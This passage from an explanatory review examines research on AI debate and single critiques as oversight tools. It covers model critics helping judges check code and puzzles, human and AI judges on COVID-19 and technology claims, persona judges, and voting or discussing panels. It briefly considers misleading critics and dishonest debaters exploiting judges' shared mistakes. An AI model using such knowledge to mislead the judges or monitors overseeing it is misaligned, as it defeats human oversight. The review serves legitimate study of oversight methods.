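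| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three results are statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Their range for the three successful pairings is therefore 7 to 16 points. Given the size of the experiment, a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely in the other two pairings.

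The comparison with the unaided judge is more important, because consultancy can make a judge worse. A single opening statement from the critic raised macro-F1 above the unaided judge's by 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points in the three successful pairings, again with no significant change in the other two. So a critic can help a judge that already has all the evidence, which the 2024 experiments had barely shown. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to know why their results differ from earlier ones. Their models were newer, their critics were free to agree, and their judges assessed one solution instead of choosing between two answers.

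### When a critic helps

One proposal is that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The first condition is that the critic must be clearly better than the judge. It is not enough for models to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. All the strong models were, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but recognising whether a solution was correct 76% to 91% of the time. This was also true in the two pairings where debate failed, so it does not predict success. In those pairings, the critic was not clearly better than the judge. With gpt-oss, the critic scored slightly below the unaided judge, and with the smaller Qwen models it was only 0.7 points ahead.

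One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. Each point counts as the start of a branch containing itself and everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, from one branch of three points and two branches of one. But the proposed program tried to build a tree for any total from 3 upward. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem, found they came out right and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge derived it independently, tried three points with a total of 3, saw the program fail and rejected it.

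The judge had all the information here but had not thought of the case that mattered. The critic's task was like finding a passage in a long story, except that the critic had to work out the evidence instead of quoting it.

In another problem, the judge ignored the evidence. The proposed program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic correctly named 0 as the input on which the program would fail, though it was wrong about what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test cases that incorrectly showed the program treating 0 as a special case and printing 1, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

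This judge often did its own checking when there was no critic, but mostly stopped when there was one. It checked in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% in the version with only opening statements. Presumably, it took a second opinion as a reason not to check for itself. Claude Opus labelled the judges' explanations using a fixed questionnaire to produce these percentages, and no person verified a sample of its labels. A few doubtful labels couldn't account for a drop this large, but small differences in the table mean little.

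A judge told to check everything can still make mistakes. Under the original instructions, judges had to distrust the first model's defence of its own solution and trace an example themselves. In one case, the debater and the critic had both correctly approved a program, but the judge overruled them because of a bug it had made up. The line just above the supposed bug made it impossible. Critics sometimes invented errors too. False objections to correct solutions made up between 3% and 11% of all their assessments on the programming problems, and less than 2% on the puzzles.

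### Rejecting wrong answers

Compared with consultancy, debate mostly helped by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. A model defending its own work made the judge more likely to agree with it, whether or not the work was good. Adding a critic reduced the share of all verdicts that approved a wrong solution:

- from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pairing;
- from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini;
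- from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus.

The share that rejected a correct solution stayed low. For someone who uses AI to check claims, accepting fewer false claims is the more valuable improvement, because accepting a false claim usually does more harm than having to recheck a true one.

The critic's effect depends on which errors the judge makes without it, though. Without any arguments, Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions, making this error in 21.0% of all cases. With the critic's opening statement, that fell to 0.8%, while wrong approvals rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. Evaluations of a critic should therefore count both kinds of error, since it may reduce one and increase the other.

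### One critique instead of a debate

The rebuttals did not measurably improve the judges' verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and the two groups' macro-F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper procedure in which an independent critic assesses an answer once and the judge sees both the answer and the critique. With the Opus models, this cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for a debate. With the larger Qwen pairing, it cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6.

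The critique has to be independent of the solution's author. On the programming problems, the researchers also gave the judge two advisers who each defended their own solution. With the larger Qwen pairing, this was no better than using one adviser, and with the smaller pairing it was significantly worse.

Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds either, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. Extra rounds may still help people who judge without seeing the evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie. This does not prove that another round would have helped, but it is a good reason not to generalise from models marking code to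 people judging a dispute over sources.

### How far to trust the two conditions

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can suggest a hypothesis but are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

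A further experiment with the larger Qwen pairing does support the first condition, because the critic helped much less when the judge was able to find the problem alone. The researchers kept the same solutions and arguments but replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic. The judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but after debate it rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. The advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the simpler instructions were also used, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

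In the successful pairings, weaker judges who saw the critic's assessment scored within 3 points of the critic, so someone who only wanted the most accurate label could have asked the critic directly. A separate judge is useful if the critic might be trying to mislead, but these critics argued for what they had actually concluded, so the experiment did not test whether a judge protects against misleading critics.

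The results also depend on whether the answer key is correct. In an earlier experiment by two of the researchers on another set of programming problems, judges approved 90% of the wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. This was largely because the key was faulty. One problem asked for a series of dates from the first day to the last, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January that gives ten dates, but the key had nine, so both debaters and the judge were counted as wrong for answering ten. The researchers reviewed all 1,140 problems in the set and found at least one fault in 57% of them.

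It is unknown whether a single critique would help in the mask dispute, because no program can check the answer. But an organiser can test both conditions beforehand on similar claims that laboratories have already settled. The organiser can first have the critic and the judge assess the claims separately, to see whether the critic is better. The judge can then assess a fresh set with the critic's comments and give reasons for each assessment. If the judge only repeats the comments, without going back to the studies, the judge is not checking them.

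## People judging claims they already hold views on

Judges who had never read the science fiction stories had no opinions about them and gave each answer close to even odds at the start, but few people are that neutral in a dispute about face masks. Two studies recorded human judges' beliefs before and after a debate. One used claims about COVID-19, on which people had strong views, and the other used claims about technologies that most people know little about.

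In both studies, judges were right more often after a debate than before it, by about 7 percentage points in the first study and 16 in the second. Judges who heard a single consultant did not improve. Both gains are less certain than these figures suggest, but both studies found that judges seldom gave up a right answer after a debate and often did after hearing a consultant.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

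Rahman and colleagues found their judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about the origin of the coronavirus, vaccines and masks, and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It also picked up to 15 claims for each judge that were close in meaning to questions the judge had answered in the survey. A session took about 11 minutes, and the judge gave a verdict before and after the arguments. The judges could not read the sources that the debaters and the consultant cited.

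The 68 judges completed 448 usable consultancies. Then 51 of them completed 448 usable debates.

| | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Debate added 31 correct verdicts in 448 sessions, while consultancy lost six. Their final accuracies differed by 10 percentage points. If every session were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 600 experiments. But each judge contributed several sessions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

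The choice of judges is a bigger problem. Everyone did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked the 51 debate judges partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more careful, and they had already practised for several sessions. They didn't start out knowing much more, since accuracy before the sessions was nearly the same in both formats. But careful, practised people may get more out of any argument, including a consultant's. The comparison would have been much cleaner if all the judges had done both formats and half had started with debates.

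The labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" also describe a person's general outlook, which has little to do with some of the claims. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines has no obvious reason to accept or reject the claim that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses, or the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure. The study is therefore better evidence of how two kinds of people respond to debates about COVID-19 than of how firmly anyone held a view on a particular claim.

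### What the 4.7 points for sceptics mean

According to the study's abstract, debate helped sceptical judges "move toward accurate views", with a figure of 4.7 points for them and 15.2 for mainstream judges. Both figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, although the abstract's wording suggests a change from before a debate to after it. The two figures average out to the 10-point gap for all judges.

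The sceptics' figure of 4.7 points is the gap between debate and consultancy, so it would be positive even if debate had no effect on their judgments and consultancy made them worse. With 216 debates and 221 consultancies, the gap is also too small to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.3).

The 15.2-point gap for mainstream judges is much too large to attribute to chance, but the study does not establish that debate helps them more than it helps sceptics. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a regression that allowed for each judge's repeated verdicts, and the difference in benefit between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.13). Both groups were about equally accurate after debates. Mainstream judges seemed to do worse than sceptics only after consultancies, and that difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). One guess is that people who trust scientific authorities also trust a consultant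 who cites them, but the experiment did not test this.

Mainstream judges changed from right to wrong much less often after debate (8.6%) than after consultancy (22.9%). If both rates are shares of all sessions, the 14-point difference accounts for nearly all of these judges' advantage from debate. Debate may therefore have helped mostly by keeping them from being misled, and done little to correct their mistakes.

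Debaters and consultants also argued differently. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the methods of persuasion in each session, and both found that debaters presented conflicting evidence for about two-thirds of the claims. Consultants did so for 43% to 56%, depending on the judge's outlook and which side the consultant was arguing. This fits the idea that an opponent shows the judge evidence that a lone adviser would leave out, although a debater naturally has more to contradict than a consultant does. Attempts to build rapport or tell moving stories were rare in both formats.

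An early version of the study tested people only on COVID-19 claims. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19, so the advantage on climate was presumably about 4. An experiment the size of the COVID-19 one would be too small to distinguish a 4-point gap from chance, so the climate result is weak support for debate unless it rests on far more sessions.

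### Ten technologies

Carro and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose ten topics on which people were likely to have weak views, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, planets around other stars and photographs of black holes. They wrote ten pairs of rival statements for each topic.

Judges first answered a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Their answers sorted them into those with a true general belief and those with a false one. They then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could carry habits or knowledge from one session to the next, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges could.

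In the debate on American supersonic policy, the first debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that an American ban kept it off profitable routes. The second said that the government had merely paid for research that led nowhere, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told the judges not to consult the internet, books or chatbots. A judge who had never heard of Concorde therefore had to decide which debater sounded more believable, while one who vaguely remembered it may have needed only the first debater's reminder to decide who was right.

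The study included five experiments with people. The researchers recruited about 690 participants and kept 507 after removing those who had rushed or failed an attention check, and some others to balance the groups. In the two experiments most relevant here, 92 judges read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant, which was also Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
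| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| **Debate, everyone** | **92** | **41.3%** | **57.6%** |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| **Consultancy, everyone** | **80** | **51.25%** | **48.75%** |

The improvement after debate was significant (p = .028, after a correction for the number of tests). The small decline after consultancy was not.

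### Starting below chance

The debate judges began at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. This is partly because of how the researchers built the questions. Each false specific statement follows from the false general belief, so people who think that supersonic aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the statement that America only researched them. The researchers also made sure that about half the judges had a false general belief. If general beliefs always decided the specific answers, starting accuracy would be about 50%.

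The result fell below that because judges with a false general belief were wrong more often than judges with a true one were right. Four-fifths of the judges with a false belief picked the false statement, while only about three-fifths of the others picked the true one. A true general belief does not always identify the true statement. For example, knowing that Concorde flew does not tell a judge what the American government did about it.

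Bad luck probably also played a part. The judges in the other four experiments answered questions from the same collection and began between 50% and 52%. If everyone in the debate group had been guessing, a result at least as far from 50% as theirs would occur about one time in nine.

Because the judges started from a low point, their final accuracy is less impressive than their improvement. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so this group alone does not show that judges who read a debate beat chance. More than half of the judges who started with a false general belief still chose the false statement at the end.

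Fortunately, the study has more data on the same point. In two of the other experiments, 232 people also read a debate and gave a second verdict alone, before they discussed it with anyone. Their results were less dramatic:

| | Judges | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
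| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Neither of the additional groups improved significantly on its own, but the 324 judges together gained about 10 points and ended clearly above chance. That gain is a better estimate of how much these debates helped a single reader than the headline figure of 16 points. It is still modest, since judges ended up right only 59% of the time.

### Is debate better than consultancy here?

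Carro and colleagues report as their first finding that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. The change under debate was significant and the change under consultancy wasn't, but that doesn't show that debate beat consultancy, though many readers will take it that way.

A change that is not statistically significant may still be large, even though the experiment cannot distinguish it from zero. With only 80 judges, the consultancy result is compatible with a true effect between a loss of about 17 points and a gain of about 12. The debate result is compatible with a gain of 7 to 26 points. Both formats could therefore have the same true effect, such as a gain of 10 points. Finding out whether they differ requires comparing them directly.

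After debate, 53 of 92 readers gave the right final verdict, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. This 9-point difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.29 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. Using all 324 debate readers instead of the 92 lowers the p-value to about 0.11, which is still not significant.

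Comparing the changes gives a different result. The debate group rose by 16.3 points and the consultancy group fell by 2.5, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.03 before correction for multiple tests. But the debate group started 10 points lower, mainly because its judges with a false general belief did badly at first. It therefore had more mistakes to correct, which biases this comparison in debate's favor.

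A fairer way is to separate the judges by their first answer:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

Debate corrected 35% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultancy did at least as well, correcting 41%. But only 11% of the judges who had started out right abandoned their answer after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

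If half of a group were right at the start, these rates would leave about 62% right after debate and 49% after consultancy. That difference is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

The consultancy judges changed their minds about equally often in both directions, as would be expected if they tended to go along with a consultant who was wrong half the time. The debate judges seem to have needed a better reason to change their minds.

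A comparison chosen after seeing the results deserves some suspicion, especially with groups this small. But the fall in harmful reversals matches what Rahman and colleagues found among mainstream judges, on a different topic and with a different model. It is the strongest argument in either study for choosing debate over consultancy. Like any advantage over consultancy, though, it depends on the consultant being wrong half the time.

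The two groups differed in other ways too. Judges in the consultancy held a conversation and had to come up with questions, while judges in the debate read a finished transcript. Pay also changed during the study and averaged £11.48 an hour for the consultancy and £16.93 for the debate, so the debate judges may have read more carefully because they were paid more.

### Do corrections carry over to related claims?

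Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed ought to do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 judges, who read a debate on one claim and then answered a final question about a different claim within the same topic. After the debate on American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

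These judges were right on 50.6% of the first questions and 58.4% of the second ones. Judges who answered about the claim they had read about were right 57.6% of the time, which is not significantly different from 58.4%. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate therefore carries over.

Failing to find a difference between two things does not show that they are equal, just as one significant result does not show that they differ. The researchers' estimate of the uncertainty runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so carry-over could be complete or almost absent. The 58.4% is also not significantly above chance.

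The 50.6% and 58.4% figures also come from answers to different questions, so the rise may have occurred because the second question was easier. A group of judges who answered the second question without reading any debate would have shown whether it was.

Carry-over seems plausible in this study because the debaters had to argue from their side's general belief. A debate about American policy was therefore also about whether supersonic aircraft existed, and a judge who accepted that Concorde had carried passengers could work out the answer about the accident. Most disputes aren't structured this way. Someone convinced by a debate that surgical masks filter better than cotton ones learns nothing about whether schools should require masks, and little about how well either kind fits a child.

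### Confidence as a filter

If judges know when they are right, an organiser can keep the confident verdicts and treat the rest as undecided. Carro and colleagues tried this with the people who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it with others. Without a filter, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. The share was 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those with a confidence of at least 85.

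The stricter filter kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, or about 60. The discarded verdicts were right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. So confidence after a debate is informative, but it can't be read as a probability of being right, because people who put their confidence at 85 or more were wrong a quarter of the time.

The same filter would probably work badly after a consultancy, because a single fluent adviser seems to make people more confident without making them better informed. The consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 although their accuracy fell slightly, so it ended about 25 points above the percentage of them who were right. After debate, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 points to 10.

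In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate also improved judges' Brier scores, while consultancy made them worse, with the most overconfidence among the judges who were surest. The exact values may be unreliable because the confidence scale was confusing, and judges who put a low number next to a right answer may only have meant "I'm guessing". This may partly explain why the scores before each session were worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%, even though more than 60% of the first answers were right.

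Debate might also help people more when they are less confident in their initial view. In the technology study, judges who began with low confidence improved by about 4 to 5 points more than those who began with high confidence. This held wherever the researchers drew the line between the two groups, but the difference was never significant.

That would be a problem if the filter were used on a subject like masks. The researchers tested it on subjects that few people feel strongly about, so a final confidence of 90 probably came from something in the debate. A judge in the mask dispute may say 90 because of an opinion formed in 2020, and the filter would keep that verdict along with the well-founded ones. The judge's rating from before the debate can help expose such a verdict.

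## AI models and panels as judges

People are slow and expensive judges. For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. Letting a model judge the debates will therefore appeal to anyone with hundreds of claims to settle. But the evidence on AI judges looks contradictory. In one study, some were more accurate than people after a debate, while in another, most did not benefit from debate.

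### GPT-4o as the judge

Rahman and colleagues had language models judge debates on the same COVID-19 claims as their human judges. Some of the judges were GPT-4o models, each given a persona taken from one of the human participants. The persona included the person's age, education, politics and religion, and their yes-or-no answers to survey questions about the pandemic, such as whether masks give real protection. Other judges had no persona. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so most of these judges matched them in capability.

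| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona, which the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, which the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Every kind of judge did better after debate than after consultancy. The gap was largest for Qwen, at 19 points.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges could help to supervise advanced AI. But it is strange that personas helped, since half of the people in the original pool thought that vaccines and masks didn't work. One possible reason is that the researchers had matched the claims to the survey questions. A persona that answers yes to "Do you think asymptomatic individuals can transmit COVID-19?" gives the judge a strong hint about the claim that infected people who don't feel ill may carry just as much virus as those who do.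 In the consultancies, persona judges also had to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a web address, while the default judges had no such rule. If the instructions differed in the same way in the debates, part of the gain may have come from that rule rather than from the personas.

The persona judges didn't imitate people especially well, either. After debates, they gave the same verdict as the human judge on 66.1% of claims. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree on about 61% even if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, on 67.9% of claims, although with its lower accuracy, unrelated errors would produce only about 58% agreement.

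It matters more how these judges would have done without a debate. Rahman and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o and Qwen without personas, but they plot the results instead of stating them. They write that for Qwen, debate "sometimes even improves over the zero-shot baseline" (the model's answers with no debate), which suggests that debate often didn't help. They report no such test for the persona judges, so nobody can say how much of the 78.5% came from the debates.

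### The same judges before and after

Carro and colleagues recorded each AI judge's answer before the debate as well as after it. The technology questions and the debating model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the same as in their experiments with people. These are the results for judges with no assigned belief, next to those for the 324 people who read a debate:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
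| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. GPT-5.2's rise, 11 more correct verdicts out of 198, is barely significant (p = .044). That p-value is calculated as if the 198 verdicts were independent, but they cover only about 100 claims, because the researchers showed each debate in both orders.

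Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, fell from a respectable score to chance, possibly because it started to choose by the order of the debaters. Every debate appeared in both orders, so a judge that always sided with the first debater would be right exactly half the time. The researchers don't report testing this explanation, but anyone with the transcripts could do so by counting how often the verdict changed when the order did.

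Consultancy worked no better than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge the researchers tested with both formats. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it heard a consultant, so debate didn't clearly beat consultancy, unlike in the COVID-19 study.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. Rahman and colleagues compared judges' accuracy after the debate, while Carro and colleagues looked at how much the debate had changed it. Claude Sonnet 4 is an excellent judge by the first measure, finishing 20 points ahead of people, but a poor one by the second, because it would have been more accurate if it had ignored the debate. Qwen2.5-7B matched people in the first study, but in the second, debate never significantly improved its accuracy and sometimes significantly reduced it.

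The models probably started so high because they already knew many of the answers. Facts about Concorde and nuclear fusion appear in the kind of text that models learn from. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, so a judge that already knows Concorde flew gains little from hearing it again. Debate can still mislead such a judge, because one debater always argues for a falsehood. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 wrong answers but abandoned 17 right ones.

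The researchers also tried to simulate people with mistaken beliefs by telling half of the model judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and half to hold the false one. People who began with a false belief were right more than twice as often after a debate as before it, but among models assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

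Without an assigned belief, the same models answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so their errors here came from their instructions rather than from stubbornness. Judges were told to respond authentically from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model balanced these demands. Every debate also included a debater who argued from the same false belief, which gave the judge new arguments it could use to stay in its role.

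Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned its assigned belief more often. When that belief was false, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, and its overall accuracy across both assigned beliefs rose from about 50% to 60%. This is one of the largest gains for any AI judge in the study. But the same model was right 92% of the time with no assigned belief and no debate, so the gain doesn't help someone who only wants an accurate verdict.

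Conflicting instructions don't explain all the failures, though. Gemma had no assigned belief when its accuracy fell to chance. With three small models, the researchers also tried to induce beliefs by altering the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, with and without written instructions. Debate lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points on average, whichever method they used.

### Which models benefit

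Carro and colleagues cautiously suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Gemma may have been unable to assess the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them. Weak judges also gained little in other experiments. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate gave two small judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, no meaningful advantage over consultancy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate helped in five of eight pairings of debater and judge on code, logic and mathematics, but not in the three weakest.

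The upper limit is harder to accept. GPT-5.2 gained from the debates even though it started at about the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4. People also fit the pattern badly, since they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters and benefited the most, although Carro and colleagues point out that people and models differ in more than ability. The researchers didn't report how often the debating model could answer the questions itself, so readers can't check whether the debaters knew more than each judge.

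### Why a second and third judge might help

If one judge is unreliable, several can vote instead. Voting helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges each get 70 out of 100 claims about masks right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

- all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343;
- exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

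The vote is therefore right on about 78 claims. But if all three judges have learned the same myths about masks and fail on the same 30 claims, the vote is right on only 70, and paying for the second and third judges gains nothing. In an intermediate case, all three judges get the same 25 claims wrong, and each makes five more mistakes at random among the rest. The vote can correct only the random mistakes, so it is right on about 74 claims.

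Majority voting also lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

Panels may also help against a dishonest debater, who can exploit a mistake that one judge always makes but will find it harder to exploit several judges who make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues ran their panels partly to test this, although their debaters were not trained to look for such weaknesses.

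### People voting

Carro and colleagues studied voting by forming 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate separately. The members never met. The researchers counted their verdicts, first equally and then giving more weight to the more confident judges.

| | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

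Both improvements are statistically significant (p = .028), and the researchers report that voting worked best of their arrangements for several judges. But the debates account for most of the 19-point rise. Scored individually, the same 216 people improved by 13 points. When accuracy is near 50%, taking the majority vote of three independent judges multiplies any individual change, up or down, by about one and a half, which turns 13 points into roughly 19. Voting made the groups score lower than individuals before the debate and higher after it.

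The benefit of voting itself is the difference in accuracy between a group and one of its members after the debate. If the members' errors were independent, a group accuracy of 62.5% implies that each person was right about 58% of the time, so voting added about 4 points with three times as many people. The significance tests compare groups before and after the debate, so they don't show that a group does better than a single person.

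Weighting the votes by confidence is easy and sensible, since confident verdicts after these debates were right more often. But it got 47 groups right, only two more than a simple majority, and that difference could easily be luck.

### Talking it over

In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room in groups of two to four. A researcher encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Talking with a consultant had similarly made people more confident but no more accurate.

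The researchers also tried a mixed arrangement, in which one person discussed the debate with two language models without being told what they were. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which isn't statistically significant. The result is weak evidence on whether people and AI judges make a good panel, because each model had been assigned one of the two statements to defend and its opening arguments were written in advance. The person was in effect reading a second debate rather than hearing what two other judges thought.

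Panels made up entirely of models did worse when they had to agree. Each panel consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In half of the three-judge panels, two copies were assigned a true belief and one a false belief, and in the other half it was the reverse. The judges read the debate, exchanged views for three rounds and gave a final verdict. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell during the discussion from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). The drop came from panels in which most of the judges had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

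Judges in the minority were more likely than those in the majority to change their answer during the discussion. Without a rule requiring consensus, 25.1% of the minority switched, compared with 8.2% of the majority. With the rule, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Lone judges gave up a right answer (29.3%) more often than a wrong one (21.1%), even though those with the right answer had been more confident. Carro and colleagues say this might challenge the premise of debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but that goes too far on this evidence. The difference isn't significant after accounting for confidence (p = .22), and the researchers suggest another explanation, that judges assigned a false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly. The judges were also talking to each other, and none had the job of exposing an opponent's mistakes.

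### Mixing models and adding judges

Carro and colleagues also built mixed panels from five models and gave each judge a demographic persona. In mixed panels of seven, accuracy rose during the discussion from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while in panels of seven Claudes it fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Mixed panels of seven also changed which outnumbered judges gave in, with those judges abandoning a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1%.

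This result is promising, but the panel's variety may not explain it. The models and the personas changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the added models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also quicker to drop an assigned false belief when they judged alone, and a panel containing them might improve for that reason. The researchers didn't try simple voting with mixed panels, which would have tested more directly whether different models make different mistakes.

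Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three in any arrangement. For panels of identical models, the design made this almost inevitable. The majority always outnumbered the minority by one judge and held the false belief in half of the panels, so a larger panel would still be wrong about half the time. Seven judges with no assigned beliefs might do better, but only if their errors differ.

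Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, measured how much ordinary judges' errors differ. They tested 16 small language models on 64,824 judgments each, in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points. If its three members had made errors independently, it would have reached almost 97%.

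They explain this with a formula. Let ε be each judge's error rate, K the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always fail together. The share of the panel that is wrong then varies from case to case with variance

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For three judges with an error rate of 10%, this is 0.03 if ρ is 0 and 0.09 if ρ is 1, the same as for one judge. The best judges shared most of their mistakes, so adding more of them was almost like asking the same judge again.

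These judges had an easier task than judging a debate, because they could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether a student's solution matched it. Some of their shared mistakes may also be faults in the program that scored their verdicts, which Laddha and colleagues acknowledge could misread some answers. Still, the jury's members shared mistakes even though they came from two different companies, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors.

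Discussion also lowered accuracy when three judges criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own. The best group, made up of copies of one model, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for that model alone. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. The researchers think that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge who is confident but wrong can persuade one who was right.

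### Choosing a person, a model or both

A model is the practical choice for judging hundreds of routine claims, but the organiser should test it first. The organiser can take claims with known answers and compare the model's verdicts without a debate to its verdicts after one. If the verdicts are no better after debate, the debates are a waste of money, and if the model already does well alone, they may make its verdicts less accurate. Some claims should be too new or too obscure for the model to have learned, because otherwise the test will mostly measure recall.

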